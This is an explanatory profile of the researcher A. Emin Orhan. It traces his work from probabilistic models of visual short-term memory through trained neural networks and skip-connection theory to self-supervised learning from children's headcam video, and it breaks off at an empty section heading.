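# A. Emin Orhan: a research career from computational neuroscience to learning from child headcam video

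## Career path and doctoral research on visual memory

A. Emin Orhan is a machine learning researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, who trained as a cognitive scientist. He is best known for studying how much a general learning algorithm can learn from what a young child sees. He and colleagues at New York University trained neural networks on video from cameras that children wore on their heads. On his website, Orhan describes the aim as understanding what modern algorithms can learn from such "human-like" data without strong initial assumptions. Before this work, he spent years studying human memory and neural networks as models of the brain.

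### Positions

Orhan's list of papers goes back to 2010, when he was already writing with the Rochester psychologist Robert Jacobs. Their paper *A Probabilistic Clustering Theory of the Organization of Visual Short-Term Memory*, which appeared online in January 2013, lists his department as Brain and Cognitive Sciences at the University of Rochester. His research-portal page at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Emin Orhan*, lists a doctorate in brain and cognitive science but no university or year. Together, the two sources suggest that he earned the doctorate at Rochester, but they don't establish exactly when.

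Orhan had moved to New York University by March 2014, as *Toward ecologically realistic theories in visual short-term memory research* (Orhan and Jacobs, 2014) lists his address as the Center for Neural Science there. Between 2015 and 2019 he published papers with the neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma on how neural populations and trained networks handle uncertainty and memory. He also published with Xaq Pitkow between 2018 and 2022, mostly on what makes deep networks trainable. Because papers appear later than the appointments that produced them, these dates do not show when either period of work began or ended.

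In his curriculum vitae, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake lists Orhan as a postdoctoral researcher from 2019 to 2023 and as "subsequently at Oak Ridge National Laboratory" (Lake, 2025). Lake was then at New York University and has since moved to Princeton. The headcam studies come from Orhan's postdoctoral years. Oak Ridge gives Orhan's current title as Research Scientist (HPC & AI), with HPC short for high-performance computing. He belongs to the Analytics and AI Methods at Scale Group, within the Advanced Technologies Section of the National Center for Computational Sciences, and the group's staff list still included him in spring 2026. His staff page doesn't give a start date. He now works mainly on datasets and models for neuroscience.

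### Basic concepts

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. An image goes in as a list of pixel values. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and at the end a list of numbers comes out, which might stand for the probabilities of "cat" and "chair". Training sets the weights. The programmer picks a measure of error, L, that is large when the output is wrong. For each batch of examples the computer works out how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step η in the direction that lowers the error:

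w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

After a great many such steps the network should also do well on examples it has never met.

In classic supervised learning, people label the images with the right answers. Self-supervised learning uses no labels and trains the network on a task made from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden part of an image from the rest. The complete image provides the right answer. This suits research on children, because nobody captions most of what an infant sees.

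No learner can learn from data alone, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, and something has to favour some rules over others. An inductive bias is an assumption that does this, built into the learner before it sees any data. For example, many image networks apply the same small filters at every position, which assumes that an edge looks the same wherever it appears. This is a fairly weak bias, much weaker than a built-in assumption that the world consists of solid objects that persist when out of sight.

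Probabilistic inference means estimating an unknown quantity by weighing each piece of evidence according to its reliability. Suppose two glances at a tilted line suggest angles of 40° and 46°, with typical errors of 2° and 4° respectively. The right weights are proportional to one over the squared error, here 1/4 and 1/16, so the first glance counts four times as much and the best estimate is 41.2°. Earlier expectations, called "priors", are weighed the same way. Someone who knows that lines in this setting tend to be near 60° should shift the estimate a little towards 60°, and shift it more when the glances are poor.

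### Memory as a distribution over groupings

The doctoral work applied this kind of inference to visual short-term memory, which holds what someone has just seen and lasts a few seconds. A typical experiment flashes a handful of simple items, waits about a second and asks about one of them. In many models, each item was stored separately, but by 2013 there was a good deal of evidence against that. Brady and Alvarez found in 2011 that people remember a circle's size as closer to the average size of the circles that share its colour, at least when colour matters to the task. Jiang, Olson and Chun found in 2000 that people detect a colour change in one square more accurately when the other squares reappear with it, which should make no difference if memory stores the squares independently.

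Orhan and Jacobs proposed that memory holds a probability distribution over all the ways of grouping the displayed items. In their theory, the observer assumes that feature values come in clusters, even when the experimenter has drawn every value independently. The probability of each grouping depends on how similar the items look, and the remembered value of an item is an average over all the groupings, weighted by their probabilities.

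Take three lines, which the observer's noisy memory has at 40°, 46° and 80°. There are five ways to group them. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and so is the rule that grouping moves each line halfway to the average of its group. (In the actual model the strength of the pull depends on how noisy the memory is and how spread out the group.)

| Grouping | Probability | First line | Second line | Third line |
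|---|---|---|---|---|
| {40}, {46}, {80} | 0.30 | 40.0° | 46.0° | 80.0° |
| {40, 46}, {80} | 0.58 | 41.5° | 44.5° | 80.0° |
| {40}, {46, 80} | 0.01 | 40.0° | 54.5° | 71.5° |
| {40, 80}, {46} | 0.01 | 50.0° | 46.0° | 70.0° |
| {40, 46, 80} | 0.10 | 47.7° | 50.7° | 67.7° |
| Weighted average | | 41.7° | 45.7° | 78.6° |

The two similar lines start 6° apart and end up about 4° apart. The third line moves less than 2° because it is probably in its own group.

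The second prediction was the new one. Suppose noise had put the first line at 44° instead of 40°. The average of the {40, 46} group would rise from 43° to 45°, and under that grouping the second line's remembered value would rise by 1°, although the second line itself had not changed. Errors for similar items should therefore rise and fall together, and this correlation should weaken as the items become less alike, because dissimilar items rarely share a group.

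Pooling information across similar items makes a memory system's estimate of each item less variable but biases it towards the group average. When the items are alike, the bias is small and the reduction in random error is large, so the total error falls.

The full version of the theory is a Dirichlet process mixture model, a statistical model with no upper limit on the number of clusters. Brady and Alvarez had explained their results with hierarchies of averages, but they needed three levels for one experiment and two for the other, and they had to specify the groups in advance. Their two-level model is the clustering theory with everything forced into a single cluster. The unrestricted model reproduced the pattern in both experiments with one set of parameter values.

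Results on other published data were more mixed. In a recognition experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues (2010), people wrongly called a new striped pattern "old" 69% of the time after seeing a varied set of patterns and 57% of the time after a more uniform set. The clustering model, before any fitting, predicted 68% and 49%. The single-cluster model did far worse on this experiment, by 177 points on a standard score that penalises extra parameters. On an earlier dataset from Wilken and Ma (Orhan later worked with Ma), the single-cluster model did better by about 3 points.

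To test the prediction about correlated errors, Orhan and Jacobs had to ask people about every item on the display, not just one as in the usual experiment. In their first experiment, people saw two or three coloured squares for a tenth of a second, waited one second and then marked the horizontal position of each square with a mouse. Each arrangement appeared 24 or 26 times, mixed in with the others, so that the researchers could correlate the errors for different squares across repetitions. The correlations were positive for squares at similar positions and declined with distance. The decline was statistically significant in seven of the eight people who saw two squares and in all eleven who saw three. Remembered positions also drifted towards the average position.

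Marking the squares with a mouse could produce correlated answers whatever is in memory, for example if someone marks the upper square and then moves the hand straight down. So the second experiment replaced marking with a same-or-different judgement. Twenty people saw two squares and then a second display, which was identical on half the trials. On the rest, both squares had moved by equal amounts, either in the same direction or in opposite directions. If the errors in memory are correlated, a shift in the same direction looks more like an ordinary memory error and should be easier to miss. People did miss these shifts more often, most clearly when the two squares were vertically aligned. The estimated correlation fell by 0.08 for each degree of visual angle between the squares. A third experiment tested eighteen people with tilted striped patches instead of squares. The correlation again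 fell as the patches differed more, by 0.02 for each degree of difference in tilt.

The correlation is hard to dismiss because it appeared in three experiments, across two features and two kinds of task. It is weaker evidence for clustering, because the single-cluster model also generates such correlations. The unrestricted model gave the best fit for six of the eight people in the two-square experiment and seven of the eleven in the three-square one, but its margins over its nearest rivals were small. In every model, the correlations also faded faster with distance than they did in people. The experiment with tilted patches showed no consistent pull towards the average orientation, so the pull in the worked example remains a prediction for orientation. Orhan and Jacobs thought that they might have tested too few arrangements, or that orientation might behave differently.

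### Capacity limits or model mismatch

The clustering theory assumed that short-term memory has a limited capacity. A year later, Orhan and Jacobs questioned how much of this apparent limit is real.

The more items a display contains, the less precisely people remember each one. The standard explanation for this robust finding was that the items must share a fixed resource. Some researchers took the resource to be a few discrete slots, and others took it to be a continuous quantity that can be spread thinly, such as a total number of neural spikes, but they largely agreed that it existed.

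Orhan and Jacobs (2014), in *Are Performance Limitations in Visual Short-Term Memory Tasks Due to Capacity Limitations*, offered another explanation, which they called model mismatch. Laboratory displays usually contain items with independent, random features, whereas neighbouring edges in natural scenes tend to run parallel or join into smooth contours. A visual system adapted to natural scenes will treat the items on a display as related and use each one to correct its memory of the others. For example, it will take a line at 80° as evidence that a neighbouring line, remembered at 40°, was steeper. This correction helps in natural scenes but adds error on a random display, and within the usual range of display sizes, each further item increases the error. Telling people that the display is random may not help, because the expectation is part of the visual system rather than a conscious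 belief.

They tested the idea in simulation, with displays of one to six items and 100,000 trials for most settings. The key assumption was that the noise in each item's memory stayed the same however many items there were, so no resource was divided among them. They fitted precision (one over the standard deviation of the errors) as a power function of the number of items, N. A more negative exponent means that precision falls more steeply as items are added.

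| Case | Exponent of N |
|---|---|
| People, in earlier experiments | −0.60 to −0.75 |
| Shared resource, no mismatch | −0.44 |
| Mismatch only, expected correlation 0.81 | −0.12 |
| Mismatch only, expected correlation 0.96 | −0.56 |
| Mismatch only, expected correlation 0.99 | −0.84 |
| Shared resource plus mismatch at 0.81 | −0.61 |

Mismatch alone can reproduce the human data, but only if the observer expects items to be almost perfectly correlated. This is a strong assumption, and it implies that memories should be pulled strongly towards the expected values, while experiments find a weak pull or none. Orhan and Jacobs therefore proposed a second kind of adaptation, in which the visual system also records common arrangements more precisely than rare ones. Random displays are then remembered worse for two reasons, so a weaker expectation is enough to explain the data. The second effect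 also pushes memories away from the expected values, which offsets the pull. With an expectation that favours uniform displays, the exponent was −0.71.

The repair makes the account less credible, because Orhan and Jacobs themselves call their formula for the uneven noise ad hoc, and they set the weights in the expectation of uniformity by hand. They chose those weights partly so that precision would vary from trial to trial, one of the findings the simulations were supposed to explain. They show that mismatch could produce the pattern, but say that this does not rule out a resource limit. The most believable row in the table may be the last, where a moderate mismatch makes up the difference between what a shared resource predicts and what people do. Orhan, Sims and colleagues took a similar middle position in *The Adaptive Nature of Visual Working Memory* (2014), arguing that memory is severely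 limited and that limits on learning the statistics of a scene may account for part of its poor performance.

Orhan and Jacobs made the case more broadly in a companion paper of 2014. They argued that theories that divide a resource among items were made for displays of separate coloured shapes, and can't be used to count the items in a street scene, where a pedestrian has arms, a head and a face. Artificial displays are easier to control, but practice may not make up for their unnaturalness. In an experiment that Orhan and Jacobs cited, people detected contours much better from a natural cue than from an unnatural one, even after extensive training on the unnatural one. Kristjánsson and Draschkow think capacity limits are worth mapping, but in *Keeping it real* they make a similar complaint, that researchers usually measure these limits without regard to people's goals, actions and prior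 knowledge.

The simulations did suggest a way to distinguish the two explanations. When the items on the display were correlated, and the observer expected roughly that correlation, precision rose with the number of items because each item carried information about the others. Adding a shared resource removed this rise. An experiment with highly uniform displays could therefore test for the rise, but the predicted effect is small, and Orhan and Jacobs warned that it might be difficult to detect.

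## Trained networks as models of inference and memory

The clustering theory described what an ideal observer would remember, but not how neurons could compute it. At New York University, Orhan and Wei Ji Ma studied how neurons might do such calculations, using networks they trained instead of designing by hand. Orhan then studied with Xaq Pitkow why some networks are hard to train.

### Learning to weigh evidence

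A common test of probabilistic inference is cue combination. Someone who sees an object and also touches it has two noisy readings of its size, x₁ and x₂, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each reading by one over its variance, as with the two glances at a tilted line:

ŝ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If two readings are 10 and 16, with variances of 1 and 2, their weights are 1 and ½, so the estimate is (10 + 8)/1.5 = 12. Its variance is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, lower than either reading's. A plain average would give 13, with a variance of 0.75. Ignoring reliability therefore raises the typical error only about 6% above the minimum here, but it would raise it 34% if one variance were five times the other.

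People and other animals come close to this rule in many experiments, even when the reliability of the cues changes from trial to trial. How they do this is not obvious, because the brain is not given the variances and must estimate them from the same noisy activity that carries the readings.

Ma had helped to develop one influential answer, the theory of probabilistic population codes. It holds that the activity of a group of neurons represents a whole probability distribution rather than a single best guess. If the neurons' noise has a suitable form, a circuit can combine two cues by adding the activity of two groups. Other problems seemed to need multiplication and division, so theorists designed special circuits, with different operations for different tasks. These circuits were large, with the number of neurons growing at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs. The theory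 also did not explain how an animal could learn them from realistic experience.

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, asked whether an ordinary network could learn to do probabilistic inference. In most tasks, each cue reached the network through 50 simulated neurons that fired at random around an average rate. A "gain" multiplied the average rates, so a higher gain meant more spikes and a more reliable cue. The inputs fed 200 hidden units, each of which added up its weighted inputs and output the total, or zero if the total was negative. After each trial, the network received only the true value or the correct category as feedback, with no variances or probabilities.

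There were nine tasks. Besides cue combination, the networks had to:

- add the position of an object relative to the eye to the position of the eye, to locate the object relative to the head;
- track a signal that changed over time;
- decide which of two overlapping categories a tilted line came from;
- judge whether two readings had one cause or two;
- work out which odours were present in a mixture;
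- find a target among varied distractors.

The other two tasks reused hidden layers from networks that had already been trained.

The networks came close to the optimum in all nine tasks. Rules that assigned every input the same reliability did much worse, except in the eye-position task, where a plain sum is optimal. The networks also performed well under conditions that were absent from training. In one test, a network was trained on only 50 examples, in which the two cues had equal gain, either both low or both high. When the gains then differed by up to a factor of five in either direction, the network adjusted its weighting of the cues correctly, with a typical error 10.9% above the minimum.

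Orhan and Ma tested whether a trained network represents the uncertainty of its estimates, which accurate estimates alone do not show. They took the hidden layer of a network that had learned to combine two cues, froze its weights and connected it to a new network that also received a third cue. The new network could weigh the third cue properly only if the frozen layer contained information about the reliability of the first two. It performed nearly as well as possible, so the layer contained most of that information, even though the first network had never needed to output it.

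The networks were also small. For each task, Orhan and Ma looked for the fewest hidden units that would bring performance within 10% of the optimum, or 15% for visual search. That number always grew more slowly than the number of inputs, at worst roughly as its 0.56 power, so ten times as many inputs required about 3.6 times as many hidden units. A circuit whose size grows with the square of the number of inputs would need 100 times as many. Training the hidden layer was essential. When its weights were random and only the output weights were trained, errors in cue combination were more than double the minimum.

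These findings count against the claim that individual neurons must carry out special probabilistic operations, but they are compatible with the idea that populations of neurons encode distributions. The result is less surprising than it may sound, because mathematicians had already proved that a large enough network of this kind can approximate almost any smooth function. The theorem did not guarantee that small networks could learn these tasks with modest training. In Nature Communications' *Peer Review File*, one referee called the theoretical contribution "relatively incremental" and the links to neuroscience "speculative at best", while another thought the work important and timely.

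The most specific link to neuroscience was a prediction about how brains encode uncertainty. In tasks such as the eye-position one, a more reliable input activated fewer hidden units, but those units responded more strongly. The paper therefore predicts that raising a picture's contrast should make activity sparser in brain areas close to the decision. The prediction assumes a readout in which later neurons simply add up weighted activity. With a different readout, average activity reflected the uncertainty instead. One referee asked how much the analysis could mean when nobody knows which readout the brain uses.

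The comparison with real learners gave mixed results. A network given the same sequence of trials as a monkey in the line-categorising task matched the animal's learning curve, although Orhan and Ma had tuned the learning rate to fit it. The network also went through the same two imperfect strategies in the same order, which is better evidence of a similarity because they had not fitted the network to reproduce it. They had full data from only one monkey. Six people doing the task consistently beat the networks. The people had seen examples and heard the task explained, which may account for some of the gap, but Orhan and Ma also pointed out that their networks need complete retraining after changes that people adapt to easily, such as a new search target.

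Later work extended the approach to a harder problem, in which the learner must infer both what is happening and how reliable the evidence is. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* describes mice that adjusted within the first trial after the reliability changed, before any reward could have taught them to. Recurrent networks trained only with rewards also found a nearly optimal strategy.

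### Persistent and sequential memory

Tracking a signal over time requires memory, so for that task Orhan and Ma had used a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another. Its state h at time t depends on its previous state and the new input x:

h_t = f(W·h_{t−1} + V·x_t)

W holds the weights between the units, V holds the input weights, and f is a simple non-linear function. Anything the network retains about the past has to pass through W at every step.

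One way to retain a value is persistent activity, in which the same units stay active throughout the delay. In the simplest case, a unit feeds back to itself with a weight of exactly 1, so an input of 0.7 remains 0.7. The weight has to be precise, because at 0.99 about 63% of the value is gone after 100 steps. The other way is sequential activity, in which each unit is active briefly and passes the value to the next. Which unit is active also shows how much time has passed.

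Neuroscientists had reported both persistent and sequential activity in animals, but it was unclear when a circuit would use one or the other. In *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations* (2019), Orhan and Ma trained recurrent networks on several memory tasks, varying both the tasks and the circuits. The networks' activity ranged from nearly persistent to clearly sequential.

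Tasks with a more complicated structure in time favoured sequences, as did strong initial connections between different units. Delays of unpredictable length favoured persistent activity, which makes sense because a sequence has reached a different place after one second than after two, and the readout has to work at either moment. In the more sequential networks, connections from units that peaked early to units that peaked later were stronger than those in the opposite direction.

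This suggests that some of the conflicting findings in animals could come from differences between experiments. For example, always using the same delay may encourage sequences. But the networks show which solutions a training procedure tends to find, and an animal's brain learns in other ways and doesn't start from random weights. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* is a later attempt to reconcile persistent and changing activity. Slow manifolds are sets of states along which a network's activity drifts only slowly, which is a possibility between a fixed pattern and a rapid sequence.

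### Skip connections and singularities

Both projects with Ma relied on networks that trained without much trouble. In the mid-2010s this was far from guaranteed for networks with many layers, which could do worse than shallow ones even on their own training examples. Skip connections largely solved the problem. A plain layer computes

x_{l+1} = f(W_l·x_l + b_{l+1})

where x_l is the activity of layer l and b holds constants called biases. With the simplest kind of skip connection, the layer's input is also added to its output:

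x_{l+1} = f(W_l·x_l + b_{l+1}) + x_l

A common explanation was that skip connections prevent vanishing gradients. The gradient determines which way each weight moves during training, and in early layers it is a long product with one factor per layer. If every factor is 0.8, only about a thousandth of the gradient is left after 30 layers. A skip connection adds roughly 1 to each factor.

In *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, Orhan and Pitkow (2017) proposed another reason. They use "singularity" to mean a setting of the weights at which some weights can change without affecting the network's output, so training cannot use the error to adjust them. Suppose that hidden units with activities a, b and c contribute w_a·a + w_b·b + w_c·c to the next layer.

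| Singularity | When it arises | What the error can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | a is always 0 | w_a, which can take any value |
| Overlap | a and b are always equal | how w_a + w_b divides between the two (3 and 1 work as well as 2 and 2) |
| Linear dependence | for example, c always equals a + b | the separate weights: adding 1 to w_c and taking 1 from both w_a and w_b changes nothing |

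Exact singularities are rare in practice, but earlier theory on small networks had shown that learning also slows near them. A skip connection gives each unit its own input from the layer below. The unit then stays active even if its adjustable weights are all zero, and two units with identical adjustable weights still behave differently.

To test this, Orhan and Pitkow trained networks with 20 hidden layers of 128 units on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They estimated the share of directions in the space of weights that were almost flat, meaning that moving along them barely changed the slope of the error. Early in training, plain networks had the largest share of flat directions and learned slowest. Networks with skip connections to all later layers had the smallest share and learned fastest.

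They then trained 100 plain networks with 30 hidden layers, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. The ten worst were closer to all three kinds of singularity than the ten best. This is only a correlation, and a network that trains badly for some other reason might drift towards singularities as a result.

Experiments that changed the networks directly are more convincing. In one, Orhan and Pitkow took a network without skip connections and pulled each unit's bias towards its own random target, which makes units differ and helps to keep them active. Training improved, although the gradients at the start were as weak as in the plain network. An ordinary penalty that pulled all the biases towards zero didn't help.

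In another experiment, they varied the skip connections. Networks performed slightly better when each unit received a different combination of all the units in the previous layer, with the combinations orthogonal to one another, than when the connections simply copied each unit. Performance fell as the combinations became more alike. It fell even when the researchers designed the connections to keep gradients from vanishing, so vanishing gradients alone can't easily explain the drop.

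When Orhan and Pitkow chose starting weights that would cancel the skip connections, performance dropped only a little, so better starting weights were not the whole explanation either.

Networks trained with the bias method still performed clearly worse than networks with skip connections. Orhan and Pitkow closed much of that gap by adding a single layer that rescaled activity in the middle of the network, so gradient size evidently mattered too. They wrote that removing singularities was "not the only factor". They used fully connected networks, whereas most image networks of the time were convolutional (the kind with small repeated filters), and they mainly measured accuracy on the training examples. They also suggested that flat directions might help a network do well on new examples late in training. Orhan lists a 2018 workshop paper with Pitkow on degeneracy, trainability and generalisation.

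Skip connections have since become standard, including in the transformers behind today's language models, and people could use them without settling why they work. *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, lists the removal of singularities among their benefits. *Beyond Skip Connection* (2024) used the idea to design a new component for convolutional networks that was meant to reduce elimination singularities. The component improved accuracy, and its most important part was the skip connection. The evidence about singularities was indirect, because it came from the distribution of weight sizes.

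### Memory in a chain

Recurrent networks have their own version of the vanishing-gradient problem because they apply the same matrix W at every step, so a signal can fade to nothing or blow up over hundreds of steps. A popular remedy was to start training with an orthogonal W, which rotates or reflects the network's state without changing its length. In *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, Orhan and Pitkow (2019) argued that preserving length is the wrong goal when there is noise, because memory then depends on how strong the signal is relative to the noise.

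Their alternative was a non-normal matrix, which is one that lacks a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, even when complex numbers are allowed. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. A matrix W of real numbers is normal exactly when W·Wᵀ equals Wᵀ·W, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. All orthogonal matrices are normal.

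A chain of three units is a simple non-normal network. Each unit passes its value to the next:

| W: to ↓, from → | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | α | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | α | 0 |

If α is 1 and the first unit receives 5, then 2, then 7, the state goes from (5, 0, 0) to (2, 5, 0) to (7, 2, 5), so each input is held in a separate unit. If every unit instead received all three inputs and sent its output only to itself, each would end up at 14, and the separate values would be lost.

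A larger α makes the signal grow as it moves along, but the signal can't blow up because it soon leaves the chain. Noise grows as well. However, noise that enters halfway along has fewer steps in which to grow than a signal that started at the beginning. If noise of variance 1 enters every unit at every step, an input from k steps ago has a squared signal-to-noise ratio, per unit of squared input, of

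J(k) = α²ᵏ / (1 + α² + … + α²ᵏ)

With α = 2, the three units give 1, 0.80 and 0.76, for a total, known as Fisher memory, of 2.56. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky proved in 2008 that in this linear setting Fisher memory is 1 for every normal network, however many units it has, and that the maximum for any network of N units is N.

The proof covers only networks without the non-linear function f. In simulations with 100 units and several common choices of f, Orhan and Pitkow found that a chain also did better than an orthogonal network, because inputs from different times interfered with one another less. They used the chain only as the starting point for training because they didn't want to force a network to remain a chain.

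They compared two normal starting points with two non-normal ones, a chain and a chain with weak backward connections. The hardest test was to reproduce ten numbers at the end of a 500-step sequence. A run counted as a success if its error fell below half that of a random baseline. The chain succeeded in 46 of 462 runs, and the chain with backward connections in 11 of 462. Neither normal starting point succeeded in any of its 594 runs. Many of the chain's failed runs used learning rates or weights that suited it badly. The non-normal starting points also generally did better at adding two marked numbers from a 750-step sequence and at recognising handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time in a scrambled order.

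An earlier, related network that kept W length-preserving throughout training had already learned the 500-step copying task. The failures are therefore evidence against starting a simple recurrent network with orthogonal weights, but not against every method based on preserving length.

Predicting text was a more realistic test for the chains. The table shows the prediction errors, where lower is better. The LSTM is an older, more elaborate recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores and erases.

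| Network | News text, by word | News text, by character | Wikipedia, by character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity start (each unit feeds only itself) | 6.550 | 1.312 | 1.783 |
| Orthogonal start | 6.557 | 1.312 | 1.843 |
| Chain start | 6.514 | 1.308 | 1.803 |
| Chain with feedback | 6.510 | 1.307 | 1.774 |
| LSTM | 5.878 | 1.175 | 1.232 |

The chain with feedback was the best of the simple networks on all three, but its advantage was far smaller than the LSTM's lead. Initializing the LSTM's weights as chains didn't help. Orhan and Pitkow suggested that gates are better suited to handling context, and that modeling language depends more on context than on a long memory. Their attempts to train LSTMs on the long copying and adding tasks failed, so the chains had an advantage where plain storage was the main difficulty.

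Training also produced chains in networks that started without them. Networks with orthogonal initial weights always became non-normal if they learned the task. When Orhan and Pitkow ordered the units by when their activity peaked, forward connections were stronger on average than backward ones, the same asymmetry Orhan had found with Ma. Two sets of experiments with different tasks and aims thus suggest that simple recurrent networks can learn to use sequences as a solution without having them built in.

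These starting weights are now obsolete as a method for language. Transformers, which look back at earlier words directly instead of carrying them forward in a recurrent state, have replaced both simple recurrent networks and LSTMs in most language modelling. Theorists still cite the paper in work on memory. *Exponential Dynamic Energy Network for High Capacity Sequence Memory* (2025) cites it in a study of how networks store sequences, and *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (2026) cites it in work on the same measure of memory that favoured the chain.

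## Learning from children's headcam video with Brenden Lake

Orhan and Ma had shown that ordinary networks could learn to weigh evidence without circuits designed for the purpose. He and Lake then asked a similar question, about how much of what children know about the visual world a general learner could pick up from experience.

### The dispute and the recordings

Infants can tell dogs from birds at three or four months, and they seem to know some common nouns, such as "apple" and "mouth", at six to nine months. Some developmental psychologists attribute this early knowledge to strong innate inductive biases about objects, agents and space, or about how words label categories. Others, including Jeffrey Elman, put more weight on the richness of a child's experience.

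Researchers can train a network without the bias in question, which is impossible with a child. If the network still acquires the ability from what a child sees, the bias isn't necessary for that ability. A failure is weaker evidence, because a different network might succeed. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, argue that such results are more relevant when the network has no significant advantage over a child. The best language models of the time were trained on about a thousand times as much language as a child receives.

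The SAYCam dataset made a fairer test possible for vision. Three children, called S, A and Y, wore head cameras for one to two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) lists 221 hours of video from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2024) lists 194 hours from S and the same amounts from A and Y. The 2024 total of 472 hours is about 40 days of waking life.

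The sample is narrow. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) point out in *The BabyView dataset* that all three children were firstborns of highly involved academic parents. They also note that the camera's restricted vertical view often missed the children's hands and what they were handling.

### Telling segments of video apart

For the 2020 study, Orhan, Gupta and Lake developed a self-supervised method called temporal classification. A separate network learned from each child's video, as follows:

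1. Cut the video into segments of equal length. The best length was 288 seconds, which divides S's 221 hours into about 2,760 segments.
2. Take five frames a second, so that each segment supplies 1,440 images, and randomly distort their colours or turn them grey.
3. Train a convolutional network to say which segment each frame came from.

The right answer for each frame comes from when it was filmed. Within five minutes, the child's head turns and things move around in the image, but the room and the objects in it mostly stay the same. To give the same answer for all 1,440 frames, the network has to rely on what persists through these momentary changes.

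The researchers then froze the network and tested it with a linear readout. The network turns each image into a list of 1,280 numbers, z. For each category c, such as "cat" or "chair", the readout computes a score

s_c = w_c·z + b_c

and chooses the category with the highest score. Only the weights w_c and the constants b_c learn from labelled examples. A readout this simple can succeed only if the network has already made the categories easy to separate. It does not show that the network could learn a category as a child does, because the readout may need thousands of labels.

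One test used about 58,000 labelled frames from S's video, in 26 categories. Another used Toybox, a collection of videos of 12 kinds of toys and everyday objects. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a readout could do well by matching near-duplicates. To guard against this, the researchers also ran a version with one frame every ten seconds, and another in which the readout had to classify individual toys that were not in its training data.

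In every version, temporal classification beat contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. Temporal classification sometimes also beat a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Networks trained on A's or Y's video did well on frames from S, so success did not depend on training on video from S's home.

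Recognising the 1,000 categories in ImageNet itself was much harder:

| Network beneath the linear readout | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Temporal classification, child S | 20.9% |
| Temporal classification, child A | 18.1% |
| Temporal classification, child Y | 17.6% |
| Temporal classification, all three | about 25% |
| Contrastive learning on still frames, child S | 16.4% |
| Untrained network | 1.2% |

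Guessing would give 0.1% accuracy, so the networks had clearly learned something that transferred to unfamiliar photographs, but they were still wrong at least three times out of four. Even on S's own frames, the part of the image that drove a "cat" decision was usually larger than the cat, which suggests that the network also used the surroundings.

### Categories, objects and generated images

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Orhan and Lake used newer algorithms, larger networks and nine tests. Most of the networks were vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and learn how the patches relate. They start with even weaker biases than convolutional networks because they have to learn where the patches lie relative to one another. The best-performing algorithm, DINO, trained a network to give matching outputs for differently cropped and recoloured copies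 of the same frame.

The table gives each network's average score relative to that of the same kind of network trained on all of ImageNet. If the ImageNet network scored 80% on a test, a relative score of 70% would mean an actual score of 56%.

| Training data | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| 200 hours of Kinetics (short YouTube clips) | 74.5% |
| All three children | 70.2% |
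| Child S | 69.7% |
| One tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Child A | 66.5% |
| 200 hours of Ego4D (adults' headcam video) | 65.6% |
| Child Y | 64.5% |
| None | 18.6% |

The standard errors are mostly 6 to 8 points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. Results were similar across the three children, so they are unlikely to depend on one unusual home. Headcam video from adults was about as useful as headcam video from children, although Orhan and Lake could not rule out smaller differences.

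The networks also grouped things by kind. When the researchers averaged the outputs for each ImageNet category, the dog categories lay near each other, and birds, vehicles, clothes and musical instruments also formed clusters. In an untrained network this structure was weak or absent, and images with similar outputs mostly shared only a colour. The clusters are better evidence about unsupervised learning than the readout scores, because labels played no part in forming them.

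The results on objects were less clear. By combining a readout's weights with the network's final layer, Orhan and Lake could map which parts of an image contributed to a category. The maps often highlighted the right object, although the network's training included no information about where objects were, but they tended to miss small objects and spill over into neighbouring ones. The networks were also more sensitive to backgrounds than the one trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so a learner may need to see objects against many different backgrounds.

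To test image generation, Orhan and Lake trained another kind of network to turn each frame into a grid of 1,024 codes and predict each code from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. They then gave it the top half of a new picture to complete. A network trained on S's video usually continued the colour, texture and rough outline, but was poor at details such as a dog's legs.

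In the preprint of the paper, Orhan and Lake (2023) measured how far the completed pictures were from real ones (lower scores are better). For objects on a white background, the network trained on S's video scored 55.1 and the one trained on ImageNet scored 24.0. Further training on similar pictures improved the S network's score to 31.5, but a network trained only on those pictures scored 33.1, so the headcam video added little on this test.

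Orhan and Lake concluded that an innate ability to segment objects, or an innate tendency to group things by kind, "may be unnecessary". The clusters support this for grouping by kind, but the case is weaker for segmenting objects. Orhan and Lake left open whether reaching a human level would take more data or a stronger bias towards objects.

### Learning from moving images

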